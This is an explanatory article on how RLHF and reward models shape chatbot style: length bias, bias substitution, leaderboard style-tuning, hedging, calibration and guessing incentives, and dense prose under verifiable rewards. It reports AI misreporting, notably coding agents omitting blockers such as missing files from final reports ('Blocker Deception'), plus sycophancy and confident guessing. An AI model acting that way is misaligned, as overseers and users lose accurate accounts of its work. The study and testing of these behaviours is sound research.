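Ordinary training doubled the length of the 8-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard answers, while rescaling kept it almost constant. Ordinary training also produced 13.4 points of the 15.6-point rise in score, so rescaling mainly prevented unnecessary length. The smaller model's AlpacaEval score fell as its answers grew longer. Li and colleagues think long answers spread the training signal over many tokens that contribute little. Language models scored the answers on both benchmarks, so the results don't show whether people understood the shorter answers better.

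Rescaling also depends on a good choice of α. Li and colleagues first ran a short calibration and chose an α of 0.33, the largest value for which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always stayed at or above the group's average. At 1.0, answers got much shorter but improved little. The researchers also warn developers to watch for overly short answers where safety depends on a full explanation.

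### Biases that persist in newer reward models

Rescaling does not change the reward model itself. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, four of them near the top of a standard ranking, and found that old biases remained. To test for length bias, they used school maths problems, because a solution can grow longer and still be correct. They paired wrong solutions averaging 184 words with correct ones averaging 171, then had a language model expand the correct ones to an average of 477 words.

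An unbiased reward model should pick the correct solution equally often in both versions. The oldest of the five, based on a model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the short solutions but often picked the correct one once it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a padded correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length but overcorrected.

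Li and colleagues also used one of these newer reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, in the ordinary training that doubled the length of Qwen's answers. Fein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.267 between the model's scores and answer length on a broad set of prompts. The model can therefore penalise padding in maths but encourage long answers elsewhere, so a developer has to test it on the kind of question the chatbot will get.

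Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models without retraining them. Before giving a score, a reward model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers took the average list for padded correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction, p, that stands for padding. They then removed that direction from each new answer:

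h′ = h − (p·h) × p

Here p·h measures how far h points in the direction of padding. The reward model calculates its score from h′ instead of h.

To test the correction, the researchers had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04, and four of the five reward models picked better answers by a measure that adjusts for length. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The study didn't use the corrected reward models to train a chatbot.

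The method also reduced a bias against expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers had lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

The method didn't solve sycophancy. The researchers took questions that each reward model got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. The reward models slightly favoured or disfavoured text typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.4 for some models, so training could reinforce one model family's style regardless of quality.

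### Reward bias substitution

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on general prompts with the same Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ for every 100 tokens and ran the training four times each with λ at 0, 4 and 8. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the answers became shorter, but the model also became more confident and less accurate:

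| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens per answer | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for facts in free form | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

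One likely reason is that hedges take up space. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens, so the strongest penalty would take 0.72 points off an answer for including it. Reward models already tend to give answers with such phrases lower scores, and the penalty lowers them further. The shorter answer may therefore leave out the warning that it could be wrong. A length penalty can also make prose too dense.

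The experiment used one small model and one reward model, and the rise in stated confidence was modest. The fall in TriviaQA accuracy matters more, but shorter answers may also have given a small model fewer words in which to work out a fact. It is therefore unclear how much of the harm came from the push towards confidence. Still, the results show that a fix for length can work as intended and make answers worse. The benchmark scores for rescaled training don't measure stated confidence, so they can't rule out the same problem there.

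Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by whether the trained model's answers improve and whether another unwanted habit changes:

| Effect on answer quality | Other unwanted habits stay the same | Another unwanted habit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Success with a side effect |
| No change | No useful effect | Substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if somebody knows the true quality of every answer. The proof constructs four cases with the same test answers, rewards and repair but different starting models. All test results are identical, yet training produces a success, a success with a side effect, a substitution and an overcorrection. This is possible because, in the formula for the ideal trained model, each new probability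 depends on the old probability as well as the reward, and the fixed answers don't reveal the old probabilities.

One published correction for length bias fits a curve to the relationship between length and reward, then subtracts the curve. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled answers to many AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. However, training and selection compare answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. When one corrected reward model was used to choose among several answers to maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points.

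The researchers also reviewed 30 published repairs and found that no study reported enough evidence to show that its repair had removed a bias without creating another problem. Five repairs, including the team's own method from *One Bias After Another*, made answers worse in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the answers a model produced or selected, but their studies didn't check for changes in other unwanted habits. Studies of the remaining 13 didn't measure whether such answers improved.

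A better check is for the developer to briefly train two models, one with the original reward and one with the repaired reward, and compare their answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a starting model from a different family. They prove that this kind of comparison can distinguish the outcomes, but only for the habits the developer measures.

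Sycophancy is on the list because siding with a user can take fewer words than disagreeing, so a length penalty could favour it. The researchers studied 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit users who had described a conflict and been judged in the wrong by other users. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. However, sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

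### Leaderboards that rewarded style

Leaderboards gave developers another reason to favour long, decorated answers. AlpacaEval has a language model compare a chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model, and reports how often the chatbot wins. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that the win rate could easily be changed with a prompt. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, beat its own ordinary answers 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% of the time when asked for as much detail as possible.

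To correct for this, they fitted a formula to the judge's choices:

P(chatbot wins) = sigmoid(model term + length term + prompt term)

The model term reflects the chatbot's general strength, and the prompt term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. The length term depends on the difference in length but levels off when the difference is large. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero to estimate how often the chatbot would win if both answers were equally long. The win rates for the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 moved to 41.9% and 51.6%. Claude 3 Opus, which wrote shorter answers than the baseline, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

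The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. But visitors to Chatbot Arena also favoured long answers, so this agreement doesn't prove that the corrected score is free of length bias. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) showed that changing the requested length still moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. Hu and colleagues proposed comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length, instead of using a formula to correct for the difference.

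Chatbot Arena introduced a similar correction in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site added the differences in length, headings, bold type and lists to its Bradley–Terry formula. The formula uses the difference in length as a share of the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers are short. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each formatting feature. A lead of 0.249 in the Bradley–Terry formula gives an otherwise equal answer a 56% chance of winning.

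With this correction, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth to eleventh place and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. LMSYS acknowledged that a longer answer may be better, for example because it includes a useful step-by-step explanation, in which case the correction takes away credit the model deserves.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that a positive tone also helped, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time. When Arena also corrected its ranking for emojis and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

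In April 2025 that version of Maverick ranked second on the leaderboard. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025), and changed its rules. In another post the following month, Willison (2025) quoted Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be "way at the top".

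Correcting for style doesn't prevent every form of tuning. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies tested models privately on the site and published only selected scores. It also found that makers of proprietary models had more access to the site's data, which can help them tune to the leaderboard. Automated judges aren't necessarily safer. Feuer (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, reports that language-model judges put style above accuracy and safety, and that their preferences didn't correlate with direct measures of either.

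Some of what these corrections remove may still matter to users. In the Manning edition of his textbook, Lambert argues that if RLHF simply makes models more fun, "that is delivered value". A leaderboard can show rankings with and without the corrections and let readers decide. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also corrects for loading time, which is unrelated to the prose.

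None of these corrections rewards a model for being concise. If judges prefer the padded answer about indexes only because it is longer, the correction removes that advantage, and the padded answer scores the same as the plain one.

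## Keeping the hedges that carry information

A developer who wants shorter answers has to decide which caveats to cut. The over-hedged answer about database indexes has plenty of caveats but leaves out the one condition that matters. Chatbots often add stock caveats to safe claims and also state doubtful facts flatly. They can do both because several parts of training reward or penalise the hedging phrase itself, whether or not the claim is doubtful. A model can then learn to hedge in some kinds of answer and not in others, even if it makes most of its errors in the kinds it doesn't hedge.

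### Doubt, warnings and politeness

Hedges that look alike can do different jobs, and training probably encourages each for a different reason:

| Purpose | Example | Likely pressure in training | Worth keeping if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting doubt | "the index may not help" | Instructions to reward humility add these hedges, while a dislike of visible uncertainty removes them | The claim could fail, and the hedge tells the reader when |
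| Warning of harm or liability | "consult a qualified professional" | Example answers and preferences meant to make the model safe | The reader could come to harm they wouldn't foresee |
| Politeness | "you may wish to" | Courteous example answers | The blunt version would hurt or offend |

The evidence linking hedges to training is strongest for hedges that report doubt. For warnings, the link is mostly an inference. Lin and colleagues found that tuning made disclaimers and closing reminders more likely, but not which examples caused it. A rater checking for safety has a clear reason to mark down a missing warning and hardly any reason to mark down an unnecessary one, so unnecessary warnings can accumulate. The case that training causes politeness is weaker still, and rests on the example answers, which people tend to write courteously.

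The over-hedged answer ends with "you may wish to consult a qualified professional", which is both a polite hedge and a warning, although the reader only asked how an index works. A developer who simply trained the model to use "may" less often would remove this sentence, but also the useful warning about searches that match most rows.

### Rewarding humility

The paper that introduced InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), includes an early case of over-hedging. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. It listed factors such as the weight of the cannonball and the distance to the pumpkin, then possible outcomes ranging from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode.

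The OpenAI researchers suspected that their own instructions were partly to blame. They had told labellers, the people who compared answers, to reward "epistemic humility", or honesty about the limits of what one knows. The labellers may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. OpenAI had about 40 contractors, but most comparisons were judged by a single contractor. An instruction given to all of them could influence most of the data, usually with no second opinion to reveal the problem.

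The researchers didn't count how often the model over-hedged or train another version with different instructions, so this remains a plausible guess. Another answer in the paper shows that a response can hedge and still lack humility. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was "no clear answer", then offered several theories, including one from "some experts" that it helps the brain out of its altered state. It hedged the explanations but accepted the premise, which it should have questioned. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of training questions with false premises.

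### Penalising visible doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from 2023 on 284 multiple-choice questions. (The lead author is not the Zhou of *LIMA*.) It used 49 prompts, most of which asked the model to express how certain it was, to explain its reasoning, or both. On average, 20% of the answers contained a phrase such as "I'm certain" and 14% contained one such as "I'm not sure, maybe". The confident answers were right 53% of the time and the doubtful ones 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording therefore carried some information, but "I'm certain" overstated the reliability of answers that were wrong nearly half the time.

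Base models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while models trained with RLHF did the reverse. To find out why, the researchers tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities with possible reply openings, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and doubtful openings corresponds to a 99.7% preference for the plain one.

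The human judgments in the reward model's training data were much less one-sided. Doubtful phrases appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so the raters weren't favoring confident wording. Hedged answers may have been wrong more often, which could explain some of the small difference in doubtful phrases. The reward model seems to have turned a weak tendency into something close to a rule, as other reward models did with length. The capital-city test covers just one old reward model and one type of question, but the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also gave lower scores to expressions of doubt.

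In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ruled out the possibility that the hedged answers were just worse. They showed reward models the same RewardBench answers twice, adding a line that stated a confidence out of 10, once with a random low number (0 to 3) and once with a random high one (7 to 10). The reward models consistently favoured the high number, even when the answer was bad. One of them, ArmoRM, was the source of most preferences in the Skywork collection, so later reward models could have inherited its biases.

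One reward model encouraged the evasive answer about the pumpkin, while others penalized "I'm not sure", probably because the two answers look different to a judge. The pumpkin answer lists many considerations without any admission of ignorance, so it can pass for thorough, and reward models also tend to overvalue vague answers. "I'm not sure" looks like a failure to answer. A model trained on both preferences could learn to give noncommittal answers with no warning that they might be wrong.

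### How readers respond to missing hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues also tested how such habits affect readers. Participants saw hard questions about capital cities and the start of a reply from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin, then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident, and just as often when it was a plain one such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Readers evidently treat an unhedged answer as a confident one, so a model can mislead them without writing "I'm certain".

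In a longer version, participants played 50 rounds and found out after each one whether they had chosen well. One group had a Marvin whose wording always matched its accuracy. For two other groups, five of the first 20 replies had the wrong tone, and the remaining 30 rounds were accurate:

| Marvin's early mistakes | Good choices in the first 20 rounds | Good choices in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
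| Sounded sure when wrong | 76% | 86% |
| Sounded unsure when right | 66% | 98% |

The group with no misleading replies made good choices 97% of the time overall. Needless doubt did more damage at first than false confidence, but participants recovered completely once it stopped. False confidence had a lasting effect and even changed how people read honest doubt. They relied on doubtful replies 9% of the time, compared with 3% in the original setting. Each group had only 25 people, all in the United States, and a trivia game is very different from real advice. Still, the result suggests that removing a useful hedge can do more harm over time than leaving in a needless one.

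### Grading that rewards a guess

Reward models aren't the only source of false confidence. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −k for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − k × (1 − p)

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away k points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is above zero only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). That threshold is 50% for k = 1, 75% for k = 3, and 90% for k = 9. But most tests have k = 0, so the threshold is also 0, and any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". For example, a randomly guessed birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

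In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks that don't reward admitting uncertainty are a major reason why models still hallucinate (state plausible falsehoods). The team, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a scale, but the researchers think its instructions may still place an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains falsehoods.

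The paper also explains why a base model is unsure of so many facts. A model can learn spelling from patterns across words, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For facts like birthdays, the researchers prove a lower bound on errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline those questions, but a grader with k = 0 gives it no reason to.

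OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows here apply the scoring rule to its figures:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, k = 0 | 22 | 24 |
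| Points per 100 questions, k = 1 | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the ranking, so test makers don't have to agree on the ideal penalty to stop rewarding a model like o4-mini. But the models answered without being told of a penalty, and might have behaved differently if they had been.

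Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. For example, a prompt might instruct the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because it loses 3 points for a mistake. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Some national exams, such as India's JEE, also include the penalty for wrong answers in their instructions. When the threshold is explicit, the same model can do well at any threshold by answering more or fewer questions. Otherwise, developers have to guess how cautious the model should be on that test.

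The researchers also want these penalties in the main benchmarks, because a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh many tests that reward guessing. They contrast guessing with the overused opening "Certainly", which a developer can catch with a single test because dropping the word barely lowers scores on other tests. Dropping a guess, however, can lower scores on most of the benchmarks a company advertises.

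The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of today's overconfidence comes from benchmarks. OpenAI itself writes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but give developers a motive to build models that guess. Training encourages guessing more directly when the reward also treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" alike. Vempala (2025), who co-wrote the paper, describes this as a fault of post-training in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the team's paper in Nature, again argues that accuracy-based evaluation rewards unwarranted guessing.

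### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. A rate of 100% means the model always guesses when it can't give the right answer. The same calculation on the SimpleQA figures gives 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini.

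The most recent rates differ enormously between companies. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others from the firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*:

| Model | Setting | Month (2026) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum effort | October | 50% |
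| Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | October | 4% |

These rates can change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. A drop that large between two releases suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a company trains its models.

A high rate doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. Suppose one model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 20/60, or 33%. A second model gets 70 right and 15 wrong, and declines 15. Its rate is 15/30, or 50%, although it made fewer mistakes. On one of its results pages, Artificial Analysis lists MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%, and Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate, at 67%. OpenAI points out that it may be easier for a small model to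 recognise its limits. A model with no Māori can decline every question in the language, while one with a little has to judge each question separately.

The firm's overall index avoids some of this problem. Artificial Analysis says it rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise refusals, and that a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero, which amounts to k = 1. But a model can still score near the top of the index while guessing most of the time when it doesn't know the answer. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43, which implies that about 24% of its answers were wrong and that it guessed on roughly 70% to 75% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

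### Matching the wording to the doubt

Penalties for wrong answers teach a model when to answer, but not how to phrase the answer. "It's probably Nouakchott" and "It's Nouakchott" get the same mark if the grader checks only the name of the city. To train the wording, a developer needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right.

One way to estimate how likely a model's answer is to be right is to ask the same question several times. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement showed uncertainty that none of the replies expressed. Agreement is less informative, because a model can repeat a common misconception every time. The developer should therefore use questions with known answers to measure how often answers at a given level of agreement are right.

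The developer can then choose a wording for each level and write example answers to match. As a starting point, the model might state an answer plainly when at least 95% of such answers are right, say "probably" when between 70% and 95% are right, and otherwise say that it doesn't know and suggest where to look. The boundaries should depend on the stakes. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues suggest a lower standard for confident wording in entertainment than in critical work.

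Reinforcement learning can also reward honest confidence directly if the developer has the right answers. Let the model state a confidence c between 0 and 1. It earns 1 point for a right answer and loses (c − x)², where x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p² − (c − p)²

The model scores highest on average when its stated confidence, c, equals its probability of being right, p. If it is 60% likely to be right, stating 60% earns an average of 0.36 points, while stating 100% earns 0.20. Without the point for a right answer, a model could avoid every penalty by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence in it.

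Leng and colleagues designed a method that doesn't need the right answers. During training, they remove the stated confidence and let the reward model score the answer alone. They then compare this score with a running average of earlier scores:

adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

With an average of 0.6, the formula gives these rewards:

| Score without the confidence line | Reward if confidence is 0.9 | Reward if confidence is 0.2 |
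|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (better than average) | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 (worse than average) | −0.12 | 0.44 |

The model gets a higher reward for sounding sure when its answer scores well and for sounding unsure when its answer scores badly. However, the method uses the reward model's score in place of the truth. If the reward model gives a fluent mistake a high score, training will encourage the model to state that mistake with confidence. In a second method, the researchers retrained the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on preferred answers and to low confidence on rejected ones.

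They judged the results partly by calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted answers into bands by stated confidence, took the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaged the gaps. They also measured separation, the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For Llama 3 8B, answering without reasoning first, the adjusted reward changed ordinary RLHF's results as follows:

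| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 76% → 77% | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.58 → 0.58 |
| SciQ (science) | 91% → 91% | 0.07 → 0.03 | 0.65 → 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47% → 45% | 0.43 → 0.35 | 0.54 → 0.49 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 11% → 10% | 0.88 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

Calibration error fell on all four tests, but separation hardly improved and sometimes got worse. The model expressed less confidence overall but did not get much better at marking its wrong answers. A model that is right 80% of the time and adds "I'm 80% sure" to every reply has zero calibration error, but the phrase doesn't help a reader decide which replies to check. On school maths, the model's stated confidence was still roughly 90%, though it got only about one answer in ten right. Separation on the maths problems rose slightly when the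 model reasoned before it answered.

These are also small models from 2024, and they stated their confidence as a number because the prompt asked for one. Overconfidence can return when a developer changes something else, as it did when Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty. Numbers would be awkward in ordinary prose anyway. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a chatbot saying it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

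A developer can test the wording by collecting new answers, grouping them by phrase and checking how many in each group are right. If 150 of 200 answers containing "probably" are right, that 75% fits the range suggested above. But if the plain statements are also right only 75% of the time, readers learn nothing from "probably". In a long explanation, someone has to do this for each claim, because otherwise one vague disclaimer at the end could count as a hedge on everything.

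Kalai and colleagues suggest another test, which they call behavioural calibration. The tester asks the same questions with stated confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. As the threshold rises, the model should decline more questions, and the answers it gives should be right at least as often as the threshold requires. The developer can also repeat the Marvin game with real answers. If the hedges work, readers should look up the wrong answers and rely on the right ones.

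### When a report leaves out an obstacle

Some of the most useful qualifications contain no hedging word at all. Suppose a coding agent finishes a job and reports:

> I fixed the date bug and updated the tests.

A fuller report might read:

> I fixed the date bug and updated the tests, but I couldn't run them because the sample data is missing.

The second report is more than twice as long, and a count of words like "may" and "perhaps" gives zero for both. But the owner learns from the extra clause that nobody has checked the fix, so an editor who cut it as padding would make the report misleading.

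OpenAI found omissions of this kind in its newest models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception" and treats it as more serious than a fault of style.

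In the same announcement, OpenAI advertises that the models need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks. It doesn't say that this brevity caused the omissions, and a model could also leave out an obstacle because a report of success earns a higher reward. Whatever the cause, the finding shows that a missing qualification can do harm. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models could often report an obstacle when told to.

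Training a model to be brief can make it leave out problems the reader needs to know about. To check for this, a tester can delete a file the task needs, block access to a website or make one test impossible to run, then count how many final reports mention the problem. Running the same tasks before and after the training shows whether the shorter reports omit these problems more often.

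## When only correctness is rewarded: dense prose and coined terms

A coding agent can mention every obstacle and still leave its reader lost. The agent that couldn't run its tests might have reported:

> Date bug fixed; tests updated, run fixture-blocked.

This report gives the same facts as the fuller one in about a third of the words. But the owner has to know that programmers call a test's sample data a "fixture", then guess that "fixture-blocked", a term the agent made up, means the data is missing. Verifiable-reward training can encourage such reports because nobody has to understand them. If a program scores only the code, the agent gets the same reward whichever report it writes.

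### What a correctness score leaves open

Human judges often prefer longer answers, which discourages this kind of compression. Clark and colleagues therefore think dense prose more plausibly comes from verifiable rewards. They hypothesize that models learn to compress information because training rewards right answers while the context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) is limited.

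A reward for correctness can't create that pressure by itself. In the earlier formula for the ideal trained model, two answers with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other. If the starting model's correct answers are plain three times as often as they are dense, the ideal trained model's are too. The balance shifts if the developer penalizes length, or if dense wording leads to the right result more often. Without the KL penalty, it can also shift by chance, because nothing keeps the wording close to the starting model's.

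Models can drop things that a checker doesn't require. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes maths training in which the model was supposed to put its final answer in a box, but the default checker also accepted answers without one. When the reward included a term for length, two of three runs of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model stopped using the box. A strict checker accepted only 16.5% and 7.7% of their answers, while the default checker still scored them highly. Some runs without a length term also stopped using the box, mainly when training was long or fast. Retraining with the strict checker solved the problem without lowering accuracy. This fix is harder to apply to clear explanations, because a program can't check them as easily as it can check for a box.

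### A length penalty and the word "that"

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues tested whether a length penalty changes a model's grammar. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, records of events and asked for one English sentence about each. One record lists the event "mail", the agent "he", the theme "a book" and the recipient "the kids". Both "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are correct, but the second is one token longer. The reward was

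correct × well-formed − λ × tokens

where the first two terms are each 1 or 0. To count as correct, a sentence had to contain every phrase from the record in the right role, with the right verb. If the two sentences about the book have seven and eight tokens and λ is 0.03, they earn 0.79 and 0.76.

That gap is tiny, but the researchers used GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group. Once all 16 answers in a group are correct and well formed, only length separates them, so training keeps favouring the shorter form. Three of the four constructions in the training data had a shorter and a longer version: the order of gift and recipient, and the optional "that" in "the book that the professor wrote" and in "knew that the answer was wrong". The fourth, "picked up the book" or "picked the book up", was the control because both versions are the same length.

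The team tried λ at 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, with β, the weight on the KL penalty, at 0 or 0.04. They ran each combination three times, for 24 runs in all. Without the KL penalty, even the weakest length penalty led the models in every run to leave out "that" more than 98% of the time in both constructions where the word is optional.

When only correctness was rewarded, without either penalty, the runs ended with anywhere from 0% to 100% short forms, depending on the random seed (the number that determines a run's random choices).

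The KL penalty made the shift toward shorter forms more gradual. In the ideal trained model, saving one token multiplies the odds of the shorter form by exp(λ/β), where λ is the length penalty per token and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If the starting model used both forms equally often and β were 0.04, the trained model would use the shorter form 56% of the time under the weakest length penalty, 68% under the middle one and 92% under the strongest. People's preference varies with context, and they are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which is where a reader most needs the help.

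The researchers then tested six constructions that the training data had not targeted:

| Shorter form | Longer form | Effect of the length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "was sure the door was locked" | "was sure that the door was locked" | More short forms |
| "so we could follow along" | "so that we could follow along" | More short forms |
| "the old house's roof" | "the roof of the old house" | More short forms, but only without the KL penalty |
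| "ate all the cookies" | "ate all of the cookies" | Little room for change, since the original model nearly always chose the short form |
| "a falling branch hit it" | "it was hit by a falling branch" | No shift |
| "left early to catch the train" | "left early in order to catch the train" | No shift |

The habit clearly spread to other uses of "that", but to only one of the four unrelated constructions. The models didn't learn to drop "in order", though doing so would have saved two tokens. They seem to have learned a few specific ways to save tokens rather than a general rule to be brief.

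This is good evidence that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write densely. It also matches a pattern in frontier models, which used more object relatives without "that", and fewer with it, than the round-trip translations did. But other kinds of training could produce the same pattern, and developers don't publish enough about their rewards for outsiders to tell whether a length penalty caused it.

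The experiment can't explain coined terms, because the checker required every phrase from the record word for word. A model that replaced "the kids" with its own label would have lost the whole reward for correctness. The shorter form also isn't always harder to read. For example, few people would find "gave his wife a gift" harder than "gave a gift to his wife".

A simple token-saving explanation also fits badly with how much some models write. Clark and colleagues collected 45 coding sessions, and only three ended early because the replies reached a limit on their total length. All three were by Claude Opus 5, whose replies were long even though its sentences had more of the difficult features than its successor's. Pressure on length may act mainly on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which often uses most of the tokens, but the experiment didn't test that.

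### Language drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that verifiable rewards can cause a model's language to drift away from the way people write, even without a length penalty. This drift includes giving ordinary words new meanings. In the paper's example, a small model solving a problem about dog grooming writes about the cost of the dog when it means the cost of the grooming. The phrase is a coined term in the broad sense, since the model gives it a private meaning.

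The paper measures drift as the KL distance from human language to the model's language:

drift = sum over all texts of P(text) × log(P(text) / M(text))

Here P is the probability that a person would write a text in response to a prompt, M is the probability that the model would write it, and the result is averaged over prompts. A text includes the reasoning and the answer. The drift grows whenever the model becomes less likely to write something that people write.

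#### What the theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that training on correctness alone puts no upper limit on drift. To prove it, they take the reasoning that a person would be least likely to write and attach the right answer. They then imagine a series of models that produce this text more and more often. The average reward never falls below its starting value, because the answer is right, but every other text becomes rarer and the drift grows without limit.

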